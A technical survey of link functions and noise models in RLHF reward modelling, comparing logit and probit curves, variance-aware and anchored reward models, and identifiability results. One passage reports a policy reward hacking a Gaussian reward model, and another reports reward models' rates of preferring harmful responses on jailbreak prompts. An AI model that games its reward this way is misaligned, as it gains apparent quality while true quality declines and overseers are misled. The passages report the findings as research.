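Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009), in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, put the largest difference between the two curves at 0.0095, at $x = \pm 0.57$. At $x = 0.57$, the normal curve gives 71.6 per cent and the logistic 72.5. The curves cross near $x = 1.2$ and are about equally far apart near $x = 2.05$, where the normal curve is higher (98.0 per cent against 97.0). The scaling constant of about 1.7 comes from the statistics of educational testing. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, explains that it minimises the maximum difference between the curves and that Haley derived it in 1952.

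A different factor, 1.596, gives the curves the same slope at zero, and 1.814 gives the two noise differences the same standard deviation. Linacre's *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function* tabulates the ratio of the logistic gap to the normal gap that gives the same percentage. The ratio is about 1.6 near an even split, 1.65 at 80 per cent, 1.70 at 88 and 1.80 at 96, and it keeps rising because the logistic distribution has longer tails.

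The ratio of probit to logit coefficients depends on the data. Gündüz and Fokoué (2015), in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions*, fitted logistic and normal curves to a medical dataset with seven predictors of diabetes. Five of the seven probit coefficients were between 0.57 and 0.61 times their logit counterparts, and the two exceptions were close to zero.

Given the same rewards, both curves predict the same winner for every pair, but two models, one fitted with each curve, can disagree about close pairs. Gündüz and Fokoué found the links indistinguishable with a single predictor, but report that performance began to differ as the number of predictors grew, as they illustrate with a set of emails described by 57 variables. A reward model has far more parameters than that, so the two links are less certain to perform alike there than in a textbook regression.

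### How much data it takes to tell them apart

Data on a single pair cannot distinguish the logistic model from the normal one. If 76 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, either model can fit that share exactly with a suitable reward gap between A and B. Three items allow a test, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 76 per cent prefer A to B and 76 per cent prefer B to C, the logistic model predicts that 90.9 per cent prefer A to C, and the normal model predicts 92.1 per cent. If the first two shares are 90 per cent, the predictions are 98.8 and 99.5 per cent.

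Such small differences take a lot of data to detect. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, studied experiments that give a substance at three doses and record how many subjects respond. They calculated how often a significance test would reject the logistic curve when the normal one was true, and vice versa, then used the results to choose the spacing of the doses. The test needed about 1,000 observations to reach even modest sensitivity.

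Later work also found it hard to choose between the logit and probit models. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, summarises a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who tested five selection criteria. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. When one outcome dominated, only Akaike's information criterion and the deviance information criterion worked, and they needed at least 1,000 observations.

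The balance of outcomes matters because the logistic and normal curves differ most, relative to sampling error, where one outcome is rare. Suppose someone knows the rewards exactly and compares one pair of responses repeatedly. At a reward gap of 1 on the logistic scale, the logistic curve predicts that the higher-reward response wins 73.1 per cent of the time, and the normal curve predicts 72.2 per cent. It takes about 8,400 comparisons to shrink the 95 per cent margin of error to that difference. At a gap of 4, the predictions are 98.2 and 99.1 per cent, and about 900 comparisons are enough. The balance that matters is between the two responses in each pair. Balance between first and second position can simply reflect shuffling, since a developer who randomizes the order of the responses makes each position win about half the time.

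A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a particular curve. Gündüz and Fokoué quote the probabilist William Feller, who complained about a huge literature that fitted the logistic curve to the growth of everything from bacterial colonies to railways. He objected that the normal curve, the Cauchy curve (which has far longer tails) and others fitted the same data as well or better. Similarly, a Bradley-Terry model's success in predicting held-out comparisons is weak evidence for the logistic curve.

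### Rare reversals

In the tails, the absolute difference between the curves is small but the relative difference is large. The table shows the share of annotators who would choose the lower-reward response, using the matched scale.

| Reward gap (logistic units) | Reversals, logistic | Reversals, matched normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 1.80% | 0.94% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% |
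| 8 | 0.034% | 0.0001% |

At a gap of 6, the logistic curve predicts one reversal in about 400 comparisons, while the normal curve predicts one in about 4,700. *Four Reasons To Use Logit* (Zorn, 2016) quotes a textbook view that the two methods differ noticeably only when many observations have extreme probabilities. Most textbooks therefore leave the choice to taste or convenience.

Annotators would have to be extremely careful for reversals at a gap of 6 to show the shape of the noise. Clicking the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons would produce four times as many reversals as the logistic curve predicts and nearly fifty times as many as the normal curve predicts.

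Longer tails in the data could also come from Gaussian noise whose spread varies from one comparison to the next. Zorn mentions a result by Andrews and Mallows that a suitable mixture of normal distributions with different spreads is exactly logistic.

Zorn prefers logit because theory rarely specifies the noise. Of all the models that meet the constraints set by the data, the logistic model has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least further information. This is a reason to use logit by default, but it doesn't establish whether annotators' noise has logistic tails.

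### How hard a wrong label pulls

Reward models learn by maximum likelihood, so the tails also determine how they respond to surprising labels. Suppose the current rewards put the rejected response ahead of the chosen one by a large gap $g$. The two losses are then approximately

$$-\log\sigma(-g) \approx g, \qquad -\log\Phi(-g/s) \approx \frac{g^2}{2s^2} + \log\frac{g\sqrt{2\pi}}{s}.$$

The logistic loss grows in proportion to the gap, and the probit loss grows with its square. The table gives both losses, with $s = 1.702$ so that the curves match, and the slope of each as its pull on the rewards:

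| Chosen minus rejected | Logistic loss | Logistic pull | Probit loss | Probit pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 4.67 | 1.58 |
| −6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 8.46 | 2.22 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 19.98 | 3.55 |

A comparison's pull on a logit fit is a probability, so it never exceeds 1, whereas its pull on a probit fit has no upper limit. Under Gaussian noise, a reversal at a wide gap is so improbable that it counts as strong evidence against the gap. This is the right response if the label is correct, but it also means that misclicks at wide gaps get the most weight in a probit fit, though they should get very little.

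Randomly flipped labels can shrink the fitted reward scale more under a probit model than under a logit model. Suppose the reward is $w$ times some measured difference in quality, with a true $w$ of 1, and half of the pairs differ by 1 unit and half by 6. If unlimited choices are generated from the logistic curve and 1 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, a logit fit gives $w = 0.82$, which is 18 per cent too low. With the matched normal curve for both the choices and the fit, the same flip rate gives $w = 0.73$, which is 27 per cent too low. Each model has the correct curve apart from the flipped labels, so the flips account for all of the error.

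Predictions also get worse for pairs whose labels are almost all correct. For pairs that differ by 1 unit, the logit model's predicted majority falls from 73.1 to 69.5 per cent, and the probit model's from 72.2 to 66.5 per cent. A more flexible reward function could shrink only the wide gaps, so a neural network may be less affected than this one-parameter model.

Random label errors are themselves a case of a wrong link function. If annotators flip a fraction $e$ of their choices whatever the pair, a preference probability of $F(t)$ becomes

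$$F_e(t) = e + (1-2e)\,F(t).$$

This curve is still increasing and symmetric, but when $e$ is 1 per cent it levels off at 1 and 99 per cent. A developer who knows the error rate can use $F_e$ in the likelihood, which caps the influence of labels that look impossible under either noise distribution.

### From percentages to the policy

For a single pair, the fitted reward gap is the inverse of the link function applied to the observed share. Majorities of 95 and 99 per cent give logit gaps of 2.94 and 4.60, a ratio of 1.56. The probit gaps are 1.64 and 2.33 standard deviations, a ratio of 1.41, and changing the units cannot make the two ratios equal.

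Bowling and colleagues replace $1.702x$ with $1.5976x + 0.07056x^3$, which brings the logistic curve closer to the normal one, within 0.00014 everywhere. The formula converts a probit gap of $x$ standard deviations into the logit gap that fits the same percentage. The extra stretching comes from the cubic term, which hardly matters for small gaps but adds about a quarter to the linear term when the probit gap is 2.33.

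The difference also affects the KL-penalised policy, which multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by $e^{\beta t}$. In the table, the developer sets $\beta$ for each model so that a 95 per cent majority multiplies the odds by 10. The last column adds a linear link, under which the probability rises in a straight line with the gap.

| Share preferring the better response | Logistic link | Normal link | Linear link |
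|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 36 | 26 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 222 | 76 | 13 |

With the logistic link, the multiplier on the policy's odds is the preference odds raised to the power $\beta$, so it grows without limit as the majority approaches unanimity. The normal link gives a smaller multiplier for near-unanimous pairs and a slightly larger one for a 75 per cent majority. Raising the majority from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the policy's odds by a further 6 under the logit model and a further 3 under the probit model, although measuring that change with any precision takes thousands of labels on one pair.

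The link function barely matters when majorities are moderate. The reward gap implied by an 80 per cent majority is 3.4 times the gap implied by 60 per cent under the logit model, and 3.3 times under the probit model. Between 20 and 80 per cent, even a straight line joining those two points on the logistic curve stays within 2 percentage points of it. A developer whose annotators rarely agree by more than 4 to 1 therefore has little to gain from choosing between the curves. The choice matters more for clear-cut comparisons, such as a correct answer against a nonsensical one, where label errors also do the most harm.

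### Does only the order of rewards matter?

For some uses, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing link will do. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so stretching the scores without changing their order makes no difference. The finding that both links predict the same winner supports using either one for ranking, but it is based only on the predicted winner, not the size of the gap.

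Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of rewards as well as their order, because it maximises an average. Suppose annotators prefer a fair answer to a bad one 80% of the time and a good answer to the bad one 99% of the time. If the bad answer's reward is set to 0, the logit model gives the fair answer 1.39 and the good one 4.60, while the probit model gives them 0.84 and 2.33. Now compare a policy that always writes the fair answer with one that writes the good answer a third of the time and the bad one otherwise. Both models rank the three answers in the same order, but the second policy has the higher average reward under the logit model (1.53 against 1.39) and the lower one under the probit model (0.78 against 0.84).

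Comparisons between the good and the fair answer could show which model fits, since the logit model predicts that the good answer will win 96.1 per cent of the time and the probit model predicts 93.1 per cent. Without these comparisons, whether training favours the gamble depends on the assumed noise distribution.

The policy still doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant for each prompt. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the policy doesn't depend on a common scale factor either if the developer fixes the permitted KL divergence in advance. Other increasing transformations of the rewards generally change the policy, so the order of the rewards isn't enough to determine it. With the permitted divergence fixed, the developer only needs to know the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and a common scale.

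### Learning without a fixed curve

It may seem that nobody could recover reward sizes without first assuming a link function, since an unknown curve could absorb any stretching of the gaps. The additivity of gaps prevents this if the data contain enough variety. Suppose a second set of rewards fits the data equally well with a different curve, and that each gap $t$ in the first set corresponds to a gap $m(t)$ in the second. For three responses with gaps $u$ and $v$ between neighbours, both sets must add up, so

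$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

An increasing function satisfies this for a full range of gaps only if it multiplies its input by a constant. The two sets of rewards then differ only in scale, and with a fixed KL budget they lead to the same policy. Kallus proves a version of this result for policies that imply their own rewards, as in DPO, and offers three ways to train such a policy.

Kallus's first method sorts the comparisons by the reward gap that the current policy implies, fits the best non-decreasing curve to the choices, adjusts the policy with that curve held fixed, and then repeats these steps. The second method estimates the curve by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar gaps, and is constructed so that small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect. The third method, based on ranking, needs no curve. It adds the margins of two comparisons and pushes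 the sum above zero, whereas DPO pushes the chosen response ahead of the rejected one in each comparison. In practice, Kallus applies a logistic loss to that sum.

He tested them first on synthetic data, with 20-dimensional prompts, 10 possible responses per prompt and a small neural network as the policy. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The simulated choices followed

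$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

where $u$ is the true reward gap and $s$ controls how wrong the logistic assumption is. At $s = 0$ the curve is logistic. At $s = 1.5$, the largest value he tried, it is nearly flat in the middle and then steep: the better response wins 56 per cent of the time at a gap of 1 and 94 per cent at a gap of 2. Converting these shares to log odds makes the second gap look more than 11 times as large as the first, when it is only twice as large.

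All the methods did well at $s = 0$. At a KL budget of 0.2, the average reward of the DPO policy fell as $s$ grew. The ranking method still did well for small $s$ but then got worse, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. The alternating method was mediocre throughout, but $s$ barely affected it. The averaging method performed best at every value of $s$.

In the second experiment, Kallus had Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, write two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Scores from a separate reward model served as the true rewards. He then simulated choices with the same family of curves. DPO again did worse as the curve departed from the logistic, but this time the ranking method was the most stable of the three, and the other two were noisy. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively because the experiment had only four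 repetitions.

These experiments show that a badly wrong link can hurt a policy, but the curve at $s = 1.5$ is much further from the logistic curve than the normal curve is. With the best rescaling of the logistic curve, its largest gap from the $s = 1.5$ curve is still more than 12 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for the normal curve. The choices were also simulated, so the results don't show which curve human annotators follow.

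Dropping the assumption also weakens the statistical guarantee. For one fairly rich class of policies, Kallus's upper bound on the policy error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ for the averaging method and $n^{-1/12}$ for exact ranking, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data for averaging and about 4,000 times as much for exact ranking. Actual performance can be much better than these bounds, as the ranking method's stability on Qwen3 suggests.

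All three methods still assume that the same curve applies to every pair. If the noise can differ between pairs in any way that keeps its median at zero, the data determine only which response has the higher reward. For flexible reward functions, that isn't enough to recover how much higher it is.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use only that direction. Their algorithm improves a policy by trial and error:

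1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.

2. Generate $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ responses per batch, one batch from the old policy and one from the changed policy.

3. Ask a judge which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.

4. Move the parameters in the direction of the random change if the changed policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The link function must be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. The logistic, normal and linear links all meet these conditions. Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change would improve, up to an error that depends on $N$ and $D$. They also report that the algorithm was robust to misspecified links in experiments. The part of the error that comes from the vote shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many judgements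 at every step. Each step also needs new judgements, so the algorithm cannot be trained on a fixed dataset.

Reward sizes matter even here. If the logit rewards are the true ones and the judge compares single responses, the cautious policy beats the ambitious one 54.6 per cent of the time, so the majority vote favours the policy with the lower average reward. Comparing larger batches corrects this, because each batch's average is closer to its policy's true average. But the judge must then weigh one excellent answer against two bad ones, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not do this accurately for large batches.

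## Reward models that learn how noisy each response is

Annotators may agree closely about the answer to an arithmetic problem and differ widely about a poem. A Gaussian reward model can account for this by giving each response its own noise variance. If the noise is independent across responses, this is Thurstone's Case III, except that a neural network predicts each response's mean and variance instead of estimating them separately for each item.

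For each response, the network outputs a mean $r_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$. With no correlation, the probit formula for a pair becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right).$$

Suppose two explanations of the tides have mean rewards 0.5 apart and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The noise difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 84 per cent of annotators prefer the better explanation. If two poems have mean rewards 2 apart and standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6, the noise difference has a standard deviation of 2, so again 84 per cent prefer the better one.

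A Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap of 1.67. If $\beta$ is 1, that gap multiplies the policy's odds by 5.3. A policy trained on the Gaussian means would multiply the odds by 1.6 for the explanations and 7.4 for the poems.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The percentage for one pair determines only the standardized gap, the fraction inside $\Phi$, which is 1 for both pairs in the example. More votes on the same pair make the estimate of that fraction more precise, but they don't separate its numerator from its denominator.

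Comparing each response with several others can help identify its mean and standard deviation. With $n$ responses to a prompt, there are $n(n-1)/2$ standardized gaps and, after fixing a zero and a unit, $2n-2$ unknown means and standard deviations. Three responses give three gaps for four unknowns, and four responses give six gaps for six unknowns, so a prompt needs at least four responses. Each pair also needs enough votes to estimate the percentage that favor one response over the other. But preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*.

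With so few comparisons, the developer has to rely on the network to generalise across prompts. This can work for noise that differs between responses to the same prompt. If answers with jokes are chosen unusually close to 50% of the time against both weak and strong alternatives, the network can fit the pattern by giving answers with jokes a larger $s$.

A reward model can't learn noise that affects a whole prompt from the votes alone. If annotators split almost evenly on every pair of poems, the poems may be almost equally good or tastes in poetry may vary a lot. Multiplying every $r$ and $s$ for the prompt by the same number leaves all the vote percentages unchanged, and Khorasani and colleagues point out that this number can differ from prompt to prompt. The network still outputs an $s$, but that value depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and training penalties as well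 as on the votes.

### Two anchors

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues add judgements of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its utility reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together they amount to a rating of bad, normal or good. If $q_k$ is the probability of reaching threshold $k$ and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

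$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1 .$$

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 90 per cent of annotators rate response A at least normal and 40 per cent rate it good, then A has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.30. If the shares for response B are 75 and 55 per cent, its mean is 1.46 and its standard deviation is 3.64. The model predicts that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B, although 25 per cent rate B bad and only 10 per cent rate A bad. Using the same thresholds for every prompt also puts all rewards on a scale with the same zero and unit.

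These labels could in principle also test the independence assumption. If 62 per cent of the same annotators preferred B, a correlation of about 0.9 between the two noise terms would account for the difference. The anchored model does not allow correlation, so fitting it would distort the means or standard deviations instead.

Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough to identify $r$ and $s$, and that the error in both functions shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. Here $n$ is the size of the smaller dataset (comparisons or anchors), $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true functions are. With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 4$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$. The language models in their experiments have thousands of features, so the guaranteed rate is far too slow to be useful there. In a simulation with 10-dimensional prompts and responses, the anchored model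 recovered both functions. It remained better than the plain Gaussian model even with 40 per cent of the anchor labels corrupted.

They then trained reward models on datasets with several votes per comparison, using the vote shares to train the Bradley-Terry models. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The last column gives the range over three sources of anchor labels.

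| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Plain Gaussian | Anchored Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

Learning $s$ from comparisons alone made little consistent difference. The anchors helped more, but their labels came from other AI models instead of people, so they also added outside knowledge. One of those models, a Skywork reward model, scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench. The experiments include no Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. Copying can't explain the whole gain, since the 3-billion-parameter model with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash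 scored 83.8 per cent on HelpSteer3, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scores 81.7 per cent.

The labels also don't match the theory. The proof treats each label as a random draw from the same utility distribution that produces people's comparisons, but the experimenters computed the labels from a scorer's rating of each response. A response near a threshold may look uncertain only because the network can't predict that rating, so the fitted $s$ may partly measure the network's own errors.

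Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, and measured its quality with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B. The policy trained on the anchored model did well throughout training. Training on the plain Gaussian model quickly led to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model and declines in true quality.

### Disagreement from hidden context

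*Distributional Preference Learning* uses the same formula without anchors. Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret $s$ as the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

They prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons ranks responses by their mean utility. Without that condition, no method can always recover the ranking from comparisons alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and value the mention at −1, while the rest value it at +10. The mention has a mean utility of 1.2, but 80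 per cent of users prefer an answer without it.

Learning $s$ doesn't solve this problem, because a Gaussian model still gives the higher mean to whichever answer most people prefer. The true distribution of utilities is lopsided, and a mean and a variance can't represent that.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the combined data without telling the model which criterion applied to each comparison. They estimated that the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict. But this statistic compares means across prompts, so it too depends on how the network sets each prompt's arbitrary zero and unit.

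On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. The Gaussian model did so 30.5 per cent of the time when it ranked responses by their means. Ranking by the 1st percentile of utility, $r - 2.33s$, reduced the rate to 20.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent.

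A second version replaced the Gaussian with probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utility values, so the distribution could take any shape. The same percentile rule reduced its jailbreak rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left its helpfulness accuracy at 66.2 per cent. The more flexible distribution gave a better result than the Gaussian here, at least under a rule that depends on the lower tail.

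### Gaussian rewards in a logistic curve

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, combine the two kinds of noise. They draw a Gaussian reward for each response and then apply the Bradley-Terry curve to the difference:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(r_1 - r_2,\; s_1^2 + s_2^2).$$

This is equivalent to adding two independent noise terms to each response's reward, Gaussian noise of learned size and standard Gumbel noise. Because the Gumbel noise has a fixed size, doubling every $r$ and $s$ no longer leaves the probabilities unchanged. Different combinations of reward gap and Gaussian noise can still give the same probability for a single comparison. For example, the higher-reward response is preferred 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 and there is no Gaussian noise, or if the gap is 2 and each response has Gaussian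 noise with a standard deviation of about 1.95.

Sun and colleagues explain that when the model already ranks a pair correctly, extra variance lowers the probability of the observed choice, so training reduces $s$. When the ranking is wrong, extra variance raises that probability, so training increases $s$. The network therefore learns a large $s$ for the kinds of response where its mean rewards often contradict the labels, whatever the cause.

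They don't use $s$ directly as their measure of uncertainty. Instead they calculate how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, on average. For two responses, the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r_1-r_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

Under this measure, two responses with the same mean and the same $s$ count as uncertain even if $s$ is tiny, because they overlap completely. A response with an extreme mean counts as certain because it overlaps little with the others, so an error that gives a bad response a very high score could avoid the penalty at first.

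Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.2 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 82.9 for a Bradley-Terry model and 84.8 for the average of five Bradley-Terry models, which took five times as much computation. In reinforcement learning, they subtracted a multiple of the overlap from the reward. The policy trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model started to get worse after about 600 steps, whereas the policy trained on their model improved for longer and reached a higher win rate.

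### One noise scale per prompt

Khorasani and colleagues keep Gumbel noise but let its scale $q(x)$ vary with the prompt $x$. Both responses to a prompt have the same scale, so the preference probability is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{q(x)}\right).$$

This model can represent a vague prompt that makes all judgements erratic, but not a single controversial response among uncontroversial ones. It learns $q$ from labels that record how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen response. For a preference of strength $k$, the reward gap should be at least a margin $m_k$. In the main version of the method, a variant of DPO, the score for a comparison is $(r_1 - r_2 - m_k)/q(x)$.

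They prove that known margins would identify the scale exactly when no set of values for the responses has differences equal to all the margins. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these margins, so changes in the rewards can offset any change in $q$. If A beats C by 1 instead, no such values exist. Adding the scores for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves $-1/q$, which determines the scale.

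That result assumes that the scores are known, but annotators supply only choices and strength labels. Most of the training prompts also have only one distinct pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit a single function of prompt features in three stages:

1. Split the prompts into five groups, train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups, and use each policy to compute reward gaps for the group it did not see.

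2. Fit $q$ to those gaps and margins, with values restricted to between 0.5 and 2 and a geometric mean of 1.

3. Freeze $q$ and train the final policy.

They warn that the fitted scale may reflect errors of the auxiliary policies as well as noise in the annotations. A version that also adjusts for response length beat DPO in 68.0 per cent of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3 per cent on another of 800, as judged by a Skywork reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6 per cent, against 16.4 per cent for DPO. Because this version adds margins and length normalization as well as the learned scale, these gains don't show how much the noise model contributed.

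| Method | Noise | Size varies by | What sets the unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* | Gaussian | Response | Two thresholds |
| *Distributional Preference Learning*, mean-and-variance version | Gaussian | Response | Nothing in the comparisons |
| Sun and colleagues | Gaussian plus standard Gumbel | Response (Gaussian part) | The fixed Gumbel part |
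| Khorasani and colleagues | Gumbel | Prompt | Margins and an average scale of 1 |

### Disagreement and model uncertainty

Papers on these methods use $\sigma$ or "uncertainty" for two different things. One is disagreement, the spread of annotators' utilities for a response. The other is the model's uncertainty about the mean utility, which comes from limited data and, unlike disagreement, shrinks with more labels. If 10,000 annotators split evenly over an answer about abortion, disagreement may be large, but the model's uncertainty about the split should be small. Its uncertainty should be large for an answer written in a style that no annotator has seen, even if everyone would agree about that answer.

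Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their variance represents hidden context and would remain even with unlimited data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a distribution over discrete quality ratings and treats its spread as a sign of both the model's confidence and disagreement among annotators. Sun and colleagues test one measure for both purposes. It rose as they reversed more of the training labels, up to half, and was higher on unfamiliar material, such as mathematics and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. A developer therefore can't tell from a high value alone whether noisy labels or unfamiliar material caused it.

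An ensemble of Gaussian reward models could separate them if all its members used the same zero and unit. If network $m$ outputs $r_m$ and $s_m$, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_m(s_m^2)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{var}_m(r_m)}_{\text{model uncertainty}} .$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) separates annotator noise from uncertainty about the reward without using an ensemble. Its model lets the scale of the Gumbel noise depend on information about the annotator, such as age or education, and its method calculates a confidence interval for each response's reward. The interval narrows as the dataset grows, no matter how inconsistent the annotators are.

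### When to penalise variance

A developer who wants a cautious policy can subtract a penalty for variance from the mean reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty by imagining an adversary who may lower the reward distribution but pays a KL cost for changing it. If the reward is Gaussian and the adversary's cost has the same weight as the policy's KL penalty, the worst case is

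$$\tilde r = r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}s^2 .$$

Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, with no adversary, gives $r + \tfrac{\beta}{2}s^2$ instead. Whether uncertainty should lower or raise a reward therefore depends on whether the developer wants protection against errors. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty is useful only if $s^2$ tracks the model's own uncertainty.

The arbitrary unit of reward affects this ranking too. With $\beta = 1$, a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a penalised reward of 0.5, while one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5 has 0.675, so the second ranks higher. Halving both means and both standard deviations changes no preference probability in the Gaussian model, but the penalised rewards become 0.375 and 0.369, and the first response ranks higher. Adjusting $\beta$ can't correct this if the unit varies between prompts. Ranking by a percentile,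 $r - ks$, avoids the problem within a prompt because both terms scale together.

If $s$ measures disagreement, the penalty steers the policy away from answers that divide people. This helped in the jailbreak experiment, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted and the experimenters wanted harmlessness to take priority. It would be harmful in the Pell Grant example, where the answer that divides users also helps a minority most. More data won't settle which case applies, because using the penalty is a value judgment about how to treat people who disagree.

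If $s$ measures the model's uncertainty, the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting responses that the reward model may have misjudged. Fang and colleagues found that ranking by lower percentiles improved best-of-n selection. They judged the results with a single reward model, so $s$ may have helped by flagging responses that their own model had overrated. But an $s$ learned from comparisons isn't guaranteed to be accurate on unfamiliar text, where the network must extrapolate both $s$ and $r$.

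For this purpose, an ensemble or a confidence interval is a more direct tool. An ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five networks, the typical error in the estimate is about 71 per cent of the variance itself. Liu and colleagues choose the response with the highest lower confidence bound. They prove that the expected loss compared with the best available choice shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, if their model of rewards and annotators is correct.

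## Why pairs hide correlation and best-of-three choices reveal it

Reward models that learn a variance for each response still treat the noise as independent. A developer who drops that assumption needs data that can determine a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For the correlated probit model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that $\Sigma$ is identifiable from choices among three options but not from pairwise percentages, however many comparisons those percentages are based on.

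### Different models with the same pairwise percentages

If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever $\Sigma$ is, so the percentages contain no information about it. The negative theorem shows that for three or more options with any means, equal or unequal, and any covariances, infinitely many other probit models predict exactly the same percentage for every pair. The theorem first fixes the units by requiring the means to sum to zero, each row of $\Sigma$ to sum to zero, and the variances to average 1, so these models differ in more than their units.

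This happens because a percentage determines only the standardized gap

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_{ij}},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is again the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Suppose all the means differ. We can shift them slightly in any direction and then set each new $\sigma_{ij}$ to the new gap divided by the old $z_{ij}$. No percentage changes. The new standard deviations still come from a valid covariance matrix if the shift is small enough and the original options include no exact copies, which the theorem rules out. If two means are equal, $z_{ij}$ is zero whatever $\sigma_{ij}$ is, which leaves even more freedom.

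For example, suppose 63.8 per cent of annotators prefer response A to B, 63.8 per cent prefer B to C, and 76.0 per cent prefer A to C. If we fix the mean of A at 1 and the mean of C at 0, then $\sigma_{AC}$ is 1.41, and the mean of B can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows three possible means for B and the predicted choices for each when annotators pick the best of all three responses.

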